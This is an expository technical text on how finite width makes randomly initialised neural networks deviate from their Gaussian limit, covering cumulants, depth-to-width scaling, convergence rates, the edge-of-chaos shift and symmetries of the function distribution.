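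Linear networks are simple enough that Nica and Ortmann solve the recursion with several inputs exactly, at every width and depth. The solution contains an effect that the first-order recursion misses entirely. Feed two orthogonal inputs into a linear network, and look at one output neuron on the first input and a different output neuron on the second. To first order, the squares of these two values are uncorrelated at every depth. Their exact covariance is

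(1/3)[(1 + 2/n)^ℓ + 2(1 − 1/n)^ℓ − 3].

For two orthogonal inputs, the covariance C is zero after one layer and grows to 1.56 after 32 layers of 32 neurons. It arises in two steps. In one layer, the two inputs' activations become slightly aligned by chance, because orthogonal inputs have orthogonal activations only on average. This alignment then correlates the next layer's sampling noise for the two inputs. The first step is of order 1/n and the second is of order 1, so together they give a covariance of order 1/n. The first-order recursion leaves this out, but a deep network repeats the two steps many times. Nica and Ortmann's simulations of 65,536 networks of this width show the same covariance.

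### The depth-to-width ratio

When n is large, (1 + 5/n)^ℓ is close to exp(5ℓ/n), so the excess kurtosis of a ReLU network depends almost only on the depth-to-width ratio ℓ/n. The excess kurtosis is 1.43 for eight layers of 100 neurons and 1.47 for 80 layers of 1,000 neurons. By this measure, a network is close to its Gaussian limit if it is much wider than it is deep. The first-order estimate 15ℓ/n is within about 10% of the exact value when ℓ is below n/25.

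Hanin finds the same pattern beyond the ReLU. The terms of order 1/n^k in the expansion often grow like L^k with the number L of hidden layers, so they do not become negligible as n grows with L/n fixed. He calls L/n an effective depth, which controls both how much individual neurons fluctuate and how strongly different neurons depend on each other. He also finds that L/n matters for exploding and vanishing gradients, where the signals used in training can grow or shrink enormously as they pass through the layers. A simplified version of this problem occurs if and only if L/n is large.

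If the layers have different widths n₁, …, n_L, the sum 1/n₁ + … + 1/n_L replaces the depth-to-width ratio. For ReLU networks, the exact excess kurtosis is 3(1 + 5/n₁)⋯(1 + 5/n_L) − 3. This is about 1.5 for a network with ten neurons in its first hidden layer and a million in its second.

### Depth and width growing together

The usual Gaussian limit keeps ℓ fixed while n grows, so ℓ/n goes to zero. If both grow with the ratio t = ℓ/n fixed, the network approaches a different limit. For a ReLU network at one input, V_ℓ is a product of ℓ independent factors, so ln V_ℓ is a sum of ℓ independent terms. Each term has variance about 5/n and mean about −5/(2n), because the logarithm of a quantity that fluctuates around 1 is slightly negative on average. By the central limit theorem, ln V_ℓ becomes Gaussian with mean −5t/2 and variance 5t, so V_ℓ becomes log-normal. The usual limit, with V constant,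 is the case t = 0.

When width equals depth (t = 1), the mean of V is still 1, but its median is 0.08, and only about 13% of networks have a V above the mean. Most of these networks produce outputs close to zero, and a few produce very large ones. Adding Hermite terms does not help much. The k-th moment of V is exp(5t·k(k − 1)/2), so higher moments grow faster with t. As Nica and Ortmann point out, all orders of the 1/n expansion contribute at the same size in this regime, and no finite set of cumulants describes the distribution well.

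For a single input, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2021) also derived the exact finite-width densities in terms of Meijer G-functions, so no limit is needed. In *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2024), Jakub and Nica studied how the angle between two inputs changes from layer to layer in a deep ReLU network. At finite width the angle evolves as a Markov chain, and the depth-to-width ratio again governs its behaviour.

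### How fast the distance to the Gaussian shrinks

Cumulants describe a distribution's shape, but total variation distance directly bounds the error from replacing the network with a Gaussian. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outputs. If the distance is 0.01, the probability of any set of outputs differs by at most one percentage point between the two distributions. For two densities, it equals half the area between the curves.

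The Hermite correction gives the leading value for a ReLU network at one input. Half the area under |He₄| times the Gaussian density is 1.40, and multiplying by κ₄/24, with κ₄ = 15ℓ/n, yields

total variation distance ≈ 0.875 ℓ/n

when ℓ/n is small. A ReLU network therefore needs about 88 neurons of width for each hidden layer to bring the distance down to 1%. This bounds the absolute error in a probability, not the relative error for rare outputs.

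Favaro, Hanin and colleagues proved in *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) that for one input the distance is at most a constant times 1/n at any fixed depth. They also proved a lower bound of the same order for the distance to the Gaussian with the network's own variance, so the 1/n rate cannot be improved. For several inputs they proved only a 1/√n bound, in a weaker distance based on convex sets of outputs, and conjectured that 1/n holds there too.

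Celli and Peccati (2025), in *Entropic bounds for conditionally Gaussian vectors and applications to neural networks*, proved the rate 1/n in total variation distance for any finite number of inputs. In a typical network, the empirical kernel deviates from its limit by about 1/√n, so a proof that compares each network's conditional Gaussian with the limit before averaging can give no better rate than 1/√n. Celli and Peccati average over the hidden weights first. Their bound contains the deviation of the average empirical kernel from its limit and a term that behaves like the kernel's squared fluctuation, both of order 1/n.

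Their theorem requires the limiting kernel matrix of the inputs to be invertible. For continuous activation functions that are not polynomials, this holds if the inputs are distinct and the network has biases. Without biases, no input may be a multiple of another. For example, the condition fails for a ReLU network with one-dimensional input and no biases, because f(2) = 2f(1) for every draw of the weights. The two outputs therefore always lie on one line and have no joint density.

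The distribution of the whole random function also converges, but the known bounds are much weaker. Favaro and colleagues measure the distance between two distributions by how far one must move functions drawn from one to match functions drawn from the other. For smooth activation functions and the ReLU, their upper bound falls only as n^(−1/8), so halving it requires 256 times the width. They have no matching lower bound, so the true rate could be faster.

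Including the fourth-order Hermite term makes the approximation error for a finite set of inputs shrink as 1/n² instead of 1/n. Nica and Ortmann prove this by applying the expansion that produces the Hermite term to the average of any test function bounded by 1, and showing that the remainder is of order 1/n² or smaller.

Celli proves that, for every whole number m, an expansion with enough Hermite terms comes within order n^(−m) of the network's distribution. She also proves that this rate is optimal if the expansion starts from the Gaussian with the network's mean covariance. If it starts from the infinite-width kernel instead, the upper bound still holds, but the expansion needs an extra second-order Hermite term to correct for the shift of order 1/n in the mean covariance. In Bayesian prediction, if the likelihood of the data is a bounded, continuous function of the network's outputs,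 replacing the network's prior with the expansion changes the posterior by at most order n^(−m).

These rates agree with the sizes of the cumulants. Nica and Ortmann credit Hanin with the proof that the 2k-th cumulant is of order n^(1−k) at any fixed depth. The sixth is therefore of order 1/n², and so is the error that remains after correcting for the fourth. These rates all treat the depth as fixed and absorb it into the constants. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) reports a bound on the distance to the limit for Gaussian weights that shows the dependence on depth. It is of the order of the sum of 1/width over the hidden layers, which for equal widths is again the depth-to-width ratio L/n. The paper's own bounds also cover non-Gaussian weights and can be used when depth and width grow together.

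### The shift of the edge of chaos

Finite width also moves a boundary that matters for training very deep networks. Give the weights variance σ_w², apart from the prefactor 1/√n, and the biases variance σ_b², and send two nearby inputs through the network. At infinite width, each layer multiplies the squared distance between them by the same factor

χ = σ_w² E[φ′(u)²],

where u is Gaussian with the steady variance of the weighted sums. If χ is below 1, differences between inputs die out with depth and the output no longer depends on which input the network received. If χ is above 1, small differences grow until nearby inputs have unrelated outputs. The boundary χ = 1 is the edge of chaos. Very deep networks without additional stabilising components train best when their initial weights lie on it.

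Whether finite width moves this boundary was in dispute. Calculations that expand averages over networks in powers of 1/n found no shift at first order, while simulations put the boundary at a larger σ_w². Caesar settles the question by following the logarithm of the squared distance. At finite width, the factor by which a layer multiplies the squared distance is σ_w² times an average over n neurons, so it fluctuates, and the logarithm performs a random walk with one step per layer. The mean step is

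ln χ + a/n, with a < 0.

The constant a is negative mainly because the logarithm of a fluctuating average is lower on average than the logarithm of its mean, which is also why ln V has a negative mean in the log-normal regime. The value of a is −5/2 for ReLU and −1 for a linear network. For tanh, a also depends on two smaller effects: the size of the signal fluctuates, and the difference between the two inputs becomes partly aligned with the signal by chance. Caesar computes a = −1.68 for tanh at σ_b² = 0.05, using Gaussian averages of tanh and its derivatives.

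On the infinite-width boundary ln χ = 0, so the typical distance shrinks by a factor exp(a/n) per layer. To keep it constant, χ must be slightly above 1, which requires larger weights. For tanh at σ_b² = 0.05, the boundary shifts by 7.9/n in σ_w², which moves it from 1.76 to 1.88 at n = 64. Without biases the shift is larger and falls only as 1/√n, because ln χ hardly changes with σ_w² near the zero-bias end of the boundary. The boundary there is at σ_w² = 1 for infinite width, about 1.13 for n = 256 and about 1.31 for n = 64.

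Caesar tested the formula with simulations that need no weight matrices. Once one layer is fixed, the two inputs' values at a neuron in the next layer are jointly Gaussian, with variances and covariance given by averages over the fixed layer. Drawing n such pairs therefore samples the next layer exactly, for any width n. Caesar ran the simulations at widths from 16 to 1,024 and took the boundary to be the σ_w² at which the measured mean step changes sign. For n of 256 or more, the result agreed with the formula within statistical error. At n = 64, the measured shift was 0.14, compared with the predicted 0.12. This gap narrows with width, as expected from the next order in 1/n.

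Orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector up to a constant factor, can be used to test the mechanism. They don't move the infinite-width boundary, but they remove much of the fluctuation, so the shift should be smaller. The measured shift was about four times smaller. It was also 13 to 18% below the theoretical prediction for this case, a discrepancy that Caesar could not explain.

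The earlier calculations and the simulations disagreed because the calculations gave the mean over many networks, while the simulations showed the behavior of typical ones. In Caesar's illustration, each layer multiplies the squared distance by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The mean stays constant, but in most networks the distance falls by about 1% every two layers, since 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. A few networks with unusually many factors of 1.1 keep the mean from falling. In real networks the mean distance even grows slightly on the infinite-width boundary, so the boundary for the mean moves towards smaller weights, while the one for a typical network moves towards larger ones. Expansions of averages also stop at a fixed order in ℓ/n, where exp(cℓ/n) and 1 + cℓ/n are indistinguishable, so a small shift of the boundary appears as an ordinary correction to the kernel.

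Gradients follow the same random walk backwards through the network, so the same shift applies to them. In tanh networks of width 64 on the infinite-width boundary, the median squared gradient 96 layers below the output is 8% of its value at the output. On the shifted boundary it is 83%.

The effect on trained accuracy is much smaller. Caesar trained a hundred tanh networks per setting, each with 96 layers of 64 neurons, for two passes through MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Average test accuracy was 90.3% for networks that started on the shifted boundary and 89.3% for those that started on the infinite-width boundary, a difference within the statistical error. A common rule that sets σ_w² = 1 without biases reached 71.3%. Most of the gain over such rules came from choosing a good point along the boundary and a better scale for the first layer. The 1/n correction has a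 clearer effect on training speed at smaller widths. With 32 layers of 32 neurons, starting on the shifted boundary cut the steps needed to reach 85% training accuracy from 286 to 254.

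## Symmetries that hold at every width

Finite width gives the outputs of a random network heavier tails, makes different outputs depend on each other, and moves the edge of chaos. But some symmetries of the function distribution hold exactly at any width and depth, and proving them usually takes a few lines and no cumulants.

### What counts as a symmetry

A symmetry of the function distribution is a transformation T that turns each function f into another function Tf but leaves the distribution unchanged. This means that, at every finite set of inputs, the values of f and the values of Tf have the same joint distribution. T could, for example, rotate the inputs, so that (Tf)(x) = f(Rx), or the outputs, so that (Tf)(x) = R f(x), where R is a rotation.

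In the one-dimensional example with two rays, reflecting the input, x → −x, swaps the slopes s₊ and s₋. This turns a network with slopes 1.3 and −0.4 into a different function. But if the distribution of the hidden weights is symmetric about zero, the swapped pair is as likely as the original, so the reflection is a symmetry of the distribution over networks. This holds even for a single neuron, which is equally likely to respond on either side.

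*Equivariance* is a much stronger condition, because it applies to each network separately. A network is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in the corresponding way, whatever the weights are. Convolutional layers are the standard example, since shifting a picture by one pixel shifts the layer's response by one pixel, apart from effects at the edges. In the example with two rays, equivariance under the reflection would require s₊ = s₋ in every network. Almost no random network satisfies this, yet the reflection is a symmetry of the distribution.

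A *weight redundancy* is a transformation of the weights that does not change the function at all. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes out two of them:

- Relabelling the hidden neurons changes only the order of the terms in a sum.
- For a ReLU neuron, one can multiply the incoming weights and the bias by any positive number α and divide the outgoing weight by α, and the two factors cancel.

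*Interfaces and Modules* (2026) counts at least n₁!⋯n_L! relabellings of the hidden neurons in a network with hidden widths n₁, …, n_L. A single layer of 100 neurons allows about 10¹⁵⁸.

Attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different positions in a text, has a continuous redundancy. The layer computes a query vector and a key vector for each position with two weight matrices, and it uses the queries and keys only through their dot products. Multiplying both matrices by the same rotation leaves every dot product unchanged, so the network computes the same function. Such redundancies matter for training and for merging trained networks, but they do not constrain the function distribution because they hold for every distribution of the weights.

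### Moving the transformation into the weights

*Symmetry-via-Duality* (Maiti, Stoner and Halverson, 2021) shows how to prove symmetries of a network's function distribution without knowing that distribution. For most networks, nobody can write down its density, but an average over functions is also an average over weights, whose distribution is known because the designer chooses it. The proof does not use equivariance. It applies the transformation to the function, rewrites the result as the same architecture with different weights, and checks that the new weights have the same distribution as the old ones. If they do, the function distribution is unchanged by the transformation.

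**Rotating the outputs.** Take a network with D outputs, and let g(x) be the list of n activations in the last hidden layer, including the prefactor 1/√n. Then f(x) = W g(x), where W is a matrix with D rows and n columns, and a rotation R of the outputs gives

R f(x) = (RW) g(x).

Applying a rotation R to the output f gives the same architecture with RW in place of W. If the entries of W are independent standard normal variables, the density of W is proportional to exp(−½ Σ W_ij²). The rotation preserves the length of each column of W, so the sum of squares stays the same. It also preserves volume, so RW has the same distribution as W, and Rf has the same distribution as f.

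The argument holds for any width n, where n is the number of columns. The function g can have any depth, any activation function and any distribution of its own weights, because the rotation does not affect them.

Maiti and colleagues compare correlation functions, the expected products of outputs at several inputs, before and after the transformation. Equal correlation functions do not always imply equal distributions, because some heavy-tailed distributions, such as the log-normal, have exactly the same moments as other distributions. But the change of weights works for the average of any function of the outputs, so it also proves that the distributions are equal.

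This symmetry explains a pattern in the corrections for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. At a single input, the fourth cumulant of one output is 15/n and the joint cumulant κ of two outputs is 5/n. For any pair of variables whose distribution does not change under rotation, the ratio of these two cumulants is exactly 3. The three Hermite terms in the joint density of two outputs then combine into

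1 + (κ/8)(r⁴ − 8r² + 8), with r² = y₁² + y₂²,

which depends only on the distance r from the origin. At order 1/n the joint distribution is no longer Gaussian, but its contours are still circles.

The symmetry also means that the outputs of a finite network must be dependent wherever they are not Gaussian. This follows from a theorem that goes back to Maxwell, by which independent variables whose joint distribution is unchanged by rotation must be Gaussian. The same symmetry gives the outputs zero covariance and a common kernel.

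**Rotating the inputs.** The inputs enter a fully connected network only through the weighted sums w_j·x in the first layer. Rotating x is the same as rotating every w_j the other way:

w_j·(Rx) = (Rᵀw_j)·x,

where Rᵀ is the inverse rotation. If the entries of w_j are independent Gaussian variables with equal variance, Rᵀw_j has the same distribution as w_j, and the rest of the network is unaffected. Every correlation function therefore depends only on the lengths of the inputs and the angles between them, at every width and depth.

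The same argument works for reflections, and so for any reordering of the input coordinates. Scrambling the pixels of all images by one fixed rule leaves the function distribution unchanged. A random fully connected network of any width therefore has no built-in bias toward neighbouring pixels.

**Flipping the sign.** If the distribution of the output weights is symmetric about zero, f and −f have the same distribution, so the odd cumulants vanish. Halverson (2021), in *Building Quantum Field Theories Out of Neurons*, notes that giving the output weights a non-zero mean breaks this symmetry, since averages of products of an odd number of outputs then no longer vanish.

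None of these arguments requires independent weights. Maiti and colleagues give the example of a last layer with density proportional to

exp(−S/(2σ²) − λS²), where S = Σ W_ij² and λ > 0.

The S² term makes the weights dependent on each other, but rotations leave S unchanged, so the output symmetry stays exact. Complex-valued networks have analogous symmetries, with unitary matrices instead of rotations.

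Maiti and colleagues also tested the output symmetry numerically. They estimated correlation functions of two and four outputs for networks with D = 3 and D = 5, using between one and four million network outputs per experiment. They then applied 1,000 random rotations and measured the average absolute change in the correlation functions. The change stayed within the expected sampling error, but at small widths it was clearly above zero. They attribute this to chance fluctuations in the weights, which is plausible. An average of absolute differences is positive even when the differences are pure noise, and narrow networks produce more noise because their outputs have heavier tails.

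### The breaking function

Ferko, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Anomalies in Neural Network Field Theory*, turn the absorption argument into a formula that also measures how far a symmetry fails. Consider a transformation of small size ε, such as a rotation by the angle ε, and suppose the weights absorb it by moving from θ_a to θ_a + εξ_a(θ), where a numbers the weights. If p(θ) is the density of the weights, the *breaking function* is

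B(θ) = Σ ξ_a ∂(log p)/∂θ_a + Σ ∂ξ_a/∂θ_a.

The first sum, the score part, measures how quickly the density changes along the move. The second, the Jacobian part, measures how quickly the move expands volumes of weight space. Their sum, multiplied by p, is the net rate at which probability flows out of the neighbourhood of θ. If B is zero everywhere, the weights move but their distribution stays the same.

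Integration by parts links B to the functions. For any quantity O that depends on the weights,

average rate of change of O under the move = −E[B·O],

provided that p·O vanishes at the edge of the range of weights. If O is a product of network outputs, the left side is the rate at which the transformation changes a correlation function. If B = 0, no correlation function changes and the transformation is a symmetry.

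Multiplying a single standard normal weight θ by 1 + ε corresponds to ξ = θ. The score part is −θ² and the Jacobian part is 1, so B = 1 − θ². For O = θ², the average rate of change is E[2θ²] = 2, and the right side is −E[θ² − θ⁴] = −1 + 3 = 2. Stretching the weight is not a symmetry, and the formula gives the correct rate at which the weight's variance grows.

**Input rotation with Gaussian weights.** With two input coordinates, a small rotation moves the weights (w₁, w₂) of each first-layer neuron by ε(−w₂, w₁). The first component does not depend on w₁, nor the second on w₂, so the Jacobian part is zero. For Gaussian weights of variance σ², the score part is

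−(1/σ²)[w₁·(−w₂) + w₂·w₁] = 0.

The move is perpendicular to the weight vector, so it doesn't change the vector's length, and the Gaussian density depends only on that length. The calculation is the same in any input dimension. Each neuron contributes zero, so B = 0 for any number of neurons.

**Input translation with Gaussian biases.** Now give each first-layer neuron a random bias b_j, so that its weighted sum is w_j·x + b_j. Shifting the input by εv, where v is a fixed vector, adds εw_j·v to this sum, and the bias can absorb the change: b_j → b_j + εw_j·v. The Jacobian part is zero because the move does not depend on b_j. The score part is not zero. If the biases are Gaussian with variance σ_b², the result is

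B = −(1/σ_b²) Σ (w_j·v) b_j, with the sum over the n neurons.

For example, this symmetry fails in a linear network with one hidden layer. The network's output variance at x is |x|²/d + σ_b², which changes at the rate 2x·v/d when the input shifts along v. Substituting B and O = f(x)² into the formula gives the same rate.

Changing the bias distribution doesn't make the network translation symmetric, because the density of the biases would have to stay constant under arbitrary shifts, and no probability density is constant over the whole real line. Ferko and colleagues conclude that a standard network with independent Gaussian weights and biases always breaks translation symmetry.

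In particle physics, one of the two corresponding parts describes a symmetry that the theory's equations already lack. The other describes an anomaly, the loss of a symmetry only when one averages over all fields. Ferko and colleagues warn against carrying this distinction over to networks. If one writes a Gaussian weight as a fixed function of a uniformly distributed variable and treats that variable as the weight, the score part vanishes and the Jacobian part includes its contribution, although the distribution over functions is the same.

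### Why a non-zero breaking function does not prove a break

A correlation function changes only if the average of B times the product of outputs is non-zero, and this average can be zero even when B is not. Many weight settings give the same function, and therefore the same outputs. Ferko and colleagues show that only the average of B over all the weight settings that give the same function affects the correlation functions. If this average is zero for every function, the symmetry holds.

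One example is the rotation of queries and keys in attention. If the entries of the two matrices are independent but not Gaussian, the rotation changes their joint density and B is generally non-zero. But the rotation leaves the network's function unchanged, so the distribution over functions has no symmetry here to break. The weights that the rotation connects form closed loops, and the contributions of B cancel around each loop.

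Genuine symmetries can produce a non-zero B as well, because a transformation can often be absorbed in more than one way. In a ReLU network with Gaussian weights, one can absorb an input rotation by rotating the first-layer weights, which gives B = 0. One can also rescale a neuron at the same time, stretching its incoming weights w by a factor 1 + ε and shrinking its output weight a by the same factor. This absorbs the same rotation, since the rescaling is a redundancy, but it adds

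d − 1 − d|w|² + a²

to B when the incoming weights have variance 1/d and the output weight has variance 1. A non-zero result may therefore only mean that one has chosen an unsuitable move.

Conversely, when the weights have a limited range, B can be zero even though the transformation changes their distribution. Suppose the two incoming weights of a neuron are uniformly distributed over a square. Inside the square the density is flat and a rotation preserves area, so B is zero. But the rotation carries the corners outside the square, so the distribution changes. Integration by parts then leaves a boundary term, which must cancel the average of B for the symmetry to hold. This exception matters in practice because initial weights are often uniform.

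### A random phase restores translation symmetry

A periodic activation function removes the obstacle to translation symmetry, because its bias only needs to be uniform over one period. Take

f(x) = (1/√n) Σ a_j √2 cos(w_j·x + b_j),

with the b_j uniformly distributed between −π and π and independent of the other weights. Shifting the input by v adds w_j·v to the phase b_j. Some phases leave the interval, but subtracting a multiple of 2π brings them back without changing the cosine, and the resulting phase is again uniform for every value of w_j. The biases absorb the shift completely, as Halverson shows for all correlation functions.

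With a single neuron, f is one wave with a random height, direction, wavelength and phase. Shifting the input changes only the phase, and every phase is equally likely, so the distribution of f stays the same. This also holds for a sum of n such waves, so translation is an exact symmetry at every width. The breaking function is zero, and there is no boundary term because the two ends of the phase interval describe the same phase. If the w_j are also Gaussian, rotating the inputs is an exact symmetry too.

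The kernel follows from averaging over the phase and then over Gaussian weights of variance 1/d:

K(x, x′) = E[cos(w·(x − x′))] = exp(−|x − x′|²/(2d)).

The kernel depends only on the difference between the inputs. The finite-width corrections are also translation invariant, so the excess kurtosis is the same at every input, and the joint fourth cumulant at four inputs depends only on their relative positions.

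Meronen, Trapp and Solin (2021), in *Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity*, derive such kernels for infinitely wide networks with sine waves, triangle waves and a periodic version of the ReLU. They want a translation-symmetric prior because predictions far from the training data then return to that prior, including its full uncertainty, while a Bayesian ReLU network can be overconfident there. They also show that the distribution of the w_j determines the kernel's frequency spectrum, and hence the kernel. Their derivation is for infinite width, but absorbing the shift into the phase works at every width for any periodic activation function.

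Maiti and colleagues construct a first layer that makes a network's distribution exactly translation-symmetric, whatever layers follow it. This layer multiplies the input by a fixed matrix, keeps only the fractional part of each result and adds a bias uniformly distributed on a circle of circumference 1.

### Three classes of transformation

The Gaussian limit has mean zero, so a transformation is a symmetry of the limit if and only if it leaves the kernel unchanged. A symmetry that holds at every width also holds in the limit, because equal distributions have equal limits. Every transformation of functions is therefore an exact symmetry, a limit-only symmetry, which leaves the kernel unchanged but not the corrections, or a transformation that changes the kernel.

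Whether input translation is a symmetry depends on the architecture. For the cosine network with random phases, it is an exact symmetry at every width. For a network that Halverson calls Gauss-net, it is a symmetry only in the infinite-width limit. Gauss-net has exponential activations and the same limit as the cosine network, but its fourth cumulant changes under shifts. For a ReLU network with Gaussian biases, translation changes the kernel, so the symmetry fails even in the limit.

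| Transformation | Network | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating the outputs | Gaussian last-layer weights | exact |
| Flipping the sign of f | last-layer weights symmetric about zero | exact |
| Rotating the inputs | Gaussian first-layer weights | exact |
| Shifting the inputs | cosine with uniform phase | exact |
| Shifting the inputs | Gauss-net | limit-only |
| Shifting the inputs | ReLU with Gaussian biases | changes the kernel |
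| Rotating the inputs | independent uniform or ±1 first-layer weights, fixed d | changes the kernel |

The last row follows from Hanin's caveat that, at fixed d, the distribution of the first-layer weights still affects the limiting kernel.

The effect can be large. With d = 2, the normalised ReLU, and first-layer weights that are +1/√2 or −1/√2 with equal probability, the inputs (√2, 0) and (0, √2) both give weighted sums of ±1. Both sums are positive in a quarter of the draws, so the kernel is 2 · 1/4 = 0.5. Rotating both inputs by 45 degrees gives (1, 1) and (−1, 1). One of the two weighted sums is then zero in every draw, so the kernel is zero. The outputs at two perpendicular inputs therefore have correlation 0.5 in one orientation and 0 in the other, at every width. Uniform weights with the same variance give 0.375 and 0.25. Gaussian weights give 1/π, about 0.32, in every orientation.

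Independent non-Gaussian weights that are symmetric about zero still have some exact input symmetries. Reordering the input coordinates or flipping the sign of some of them leaves the distribution of the weights unchanged. A 90-degree rotation combines these two operations, so it is an exact symmetry even with ±1 weights.

Increasing the input dimension d can make up for non-Gaussian weights where increasing the width cannot. Tsuchida, Roosta-Khorasani and Gallagher (2017), in *Invariance of Weight Distributions in Rectified MLPs*, prove that for independent first-layer weights with mean zero and finite third absolute moment, the ReLU kernel approaches the Gaussian one as d grows. The input's largest coordinate, divided by the input's length, must shrink faster than d^(−1/4), so that no single coordinate dominates. Their checks on photographs of faces and recordings of speech suggest that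 this condition is reasonable for such data. It fails for inputs with a single non-zero coordinate, which are commonly used to encode categories. For two such inputs of length √d, the ±1 weights give a kernel of 0.5 in every dimension.

The rotation symmetry is exact whenever the distribution of each neuron's weight vector depends only on the vector's length, so the weights need not be Gaussian. Tsuchida and colleagues prove that all such distributions with finite variance give the same ReLU kernel, up to an overall scale. One example is the multivariate t-distribution, whose coordinates are uncorrelated but dependent. Its finite-width corrections still differ from those of Gaussian weights. With six degrees of freedom and the same variance as the Gaussian weights, the t-distribution doubles E[φ⁴] from 6 to 12, which raises the excess kurtosis with one hidden layer from 15/n to 33/n. The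 network with t-distributed weights therefore needs more than twice the width to come equally close to the same Gaussian limit.

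## Symmetries that only the Gaussian limit has

The one-dimensional ReLU network has symmetries in the Gaussian limit that it lacks at every finite width. Each random draw of the network gives a pair of slopes, s₊ and s₋, which can be plotted as a point in a plane. In the limit, these points form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. With a single neuron, one slope is always zero, so the points form a cross along the axes.

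At width n, each slope has excess kurtosis 15/n, and the joint fourth cumulant of the two slopes is −1/n. The sum (s₊ + s₋)/√2 therefore has excess kurtosis (15 + 15 − 6)/(4n) = 6/n. A 45-degree rotation leaves the covariance unchanged, but it is not a symmetry at width n because it changes the excess kurtosis from 15/n to 6/n.

The four rotations by multiples of 90 degrees and four reflections remain exact symmetries at every width. Swapping the slopes is an exact symmetry because it is equivalent to reflecting the input. Flipping the sign of s₊ alone is also exact, because it is equivalent to flipping the signs of the output weights of all neurons with positive w_j.

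### Why a Gaussian has so many symmetries

Collect the function's values at m inputs into a vector f, and let T be any m × m matrix. If f is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance K, then Tf is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance TKTᵀ. The mean and covariance determine a Gaussian completely, so T is a symmetry exactly when

TKTᵀ = K.

When K is the identity matrix, the matrices that satisfy this are the rotations and reflections of m-dimensional space. For any other invertible K, a change of coordinates turns K into the identity, so the set of symmetries is just as large. It has m(m − 1)/2 continuous parameters, which is 45 for ten inputs. A network with ten outputs, evaluated on ten inputs, gives 100 values, and the symmetries of their Gaussian limit have 4,950 continuous parameters. Rotations of the outputs account for only 45 of these, and that number does not grow with the number of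 inputs.

Maiti and colleagues derive the symmetry under output rotations in a different way. In the Gaussian limit, every correlation function is a sum of products of kernels, and each kernel comes with a factor that is 1 if the two output indices match and 0 otherwise. A rotation of the outputs preserves these factors, and therefore every correlation function. They add that the mean has to be zero, since a rotation would change a non-zero mean.

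At finite width the covariance no longer determines the distribution. Write the network as f(x) = (1/√n) Σ a_j h_j(x), where h_j(x) is the activation of neuron j, and let the a_j have variance 1 and a symmetric distribution. Halverson gives the fourth cumulant for this general case. In the present notation it is

κ(f₁, f₂, f₃, f₄) = (1/n) (E[a⁴] E[h₁h₂h₃h₄] − K₁₂K₃₄ − K₁₃K₂₄ − K₁₄K₂₃),

where the subscripts number the inputs. Two quantities in this formula have no effect on the limit: the fourth moment of the output weights and the average product of one neuron's activations at four inputs. A transformation that preserves K but changes the cumulant through either of them is a limit-only symmetry.

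A convenient way to test a symmetry is to compute the excess kurtosis of the weighted sum u·f for each direction u. In the Gaussian limit it is zero in every direction. At finite width it usually varies with u, and an exact symmetry must leave this pattern of variation unchanged.

The argument assumes that the neurons are independent. If they are not, Halverson's formula has an additional part, which comes from the covariances between different neurons and does not shrink as n grows. Demirtas, Halverson and colleagues use such dependence in *Neural Network Field Theories* to build a standard interacting theory from particle physics at infinite width. The limit of such a network is not Gaussian, so the condition TKTᵀ = K no longer guarantees a symmetry.

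### Rotating the outputs of a network with ±1 weights

With Gaussian weights in the last layer, rotating the outputs is an exact symmetry at every width. More generally, suppose the last-layer weights W_ij are independent and have a symmetric distribution with mean 0, variance 1 and excess kurtosis γ. For weights that are +1 or −1 with equal probability, γ = −2.

At a single input the outputs are f_i = (1/√n) Σ W_ij g_j, where g_j is the activation of neuron j in the last hidden layer. For one hidden layer the cumulant rules give

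κ(f₁, f₁, f₁, f₁) = (1/n) ((3 + γ) E[g⁴] − 3E[g²]²),

κ(f₁, f₁, f₂, f₂) = (1/n) (E[g⁴] − E[g²]²).

The weight kurtosis γ appears only in the upper line, because two different outputs use different weights and E[W₁ⱼ² W₂ⱼ²] = 1 whatever the distribution. Rotation symmetry requires the upper cumulant to be three times the lower one, but

κ(f₁, f₁, f₁, f₁) − 3κ(f₁, f₁, f₂, f₂) = γ E[g⁴]/n.

The right-hand side vanishes only for γ = 0. For the normalised ReLU with Gaussian hidden weights and |x|² = d, E[g²] = 1 and E[g⁴] = 6. Along a direction u of length 1 the excess kurtosis is

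(15 + 6γ Σ u_i⁴)/n, with the sum over the D outputs.

The table gives this for two outputs, along an output axis (Σ u_i⁴ = 1) and along the diagonal (Σ u_i⁴ = 1/2). All entries are multiples of 1/n.

| Last-layer weights | γ | Along an axis | Along the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 with equal probability | −2 | 3 | 9 |
| Uniform | −1.2 | 7.8 | 11.4 |
| Gaussian | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Laplace | 3 | 33 | 24 |
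| Gaussian, but nine in ten set to zero | 27 | 177 | 96 |

With ±1 weights, each single output is much closer to Gaussian than with Gaussian weights, but rotating a pair of outputs by 45 degrees triples the excess kurtosis. The diagonal matters in practice because classifiers compare class scores, and the difference of two scores, f₁ − f₂, is a diagonal direction. With heavy-tailed weights, such as Laplace weights, the single outputs are instead the least Gaussian.

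With a single neuron (n = 1) and ±1 weights, the outputs are f₁ = ±g and f₂ = ±g with independent signs, so every draw lies on one of the two diagonal lines of the plane. A rotation by 45 degrees moves the draws onto the axes.

The only transformations that remain exact are those that permute the outputs, flip their signs, or do both. The sum Σ u_i⁴ reaches its maximum of 1 only when u lies along an output axis, so an exact symmetry must map output axes to output axes. Permutations and sign flips are exact at any width because the weights are independent, identically distributed and symmetric about zero. For ten outputs there are 2¹⁰ · 10!, or about 3.7 billion, such transformations, but they form a discrete set, so no continuous family of rotations remains exact.

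A non-Gaussian weight distribution can have γ = 0, in which case the fourth cumulant has the full rotation symmetry. If the distribution's sixth cumulant is not zero, though, the network's sixth cumulant breaks the symmetry at order 1/n². Among independent weights with finite moments, only Gaussian ones preserve the symmetry at every order. Dependent weights can also preserve it. According to Ferko and colleagues, it is sufficient that the density of the last-layer weights depends only on the lengths of the vectors of weights leaving each neuron and on the angles between these vectors.

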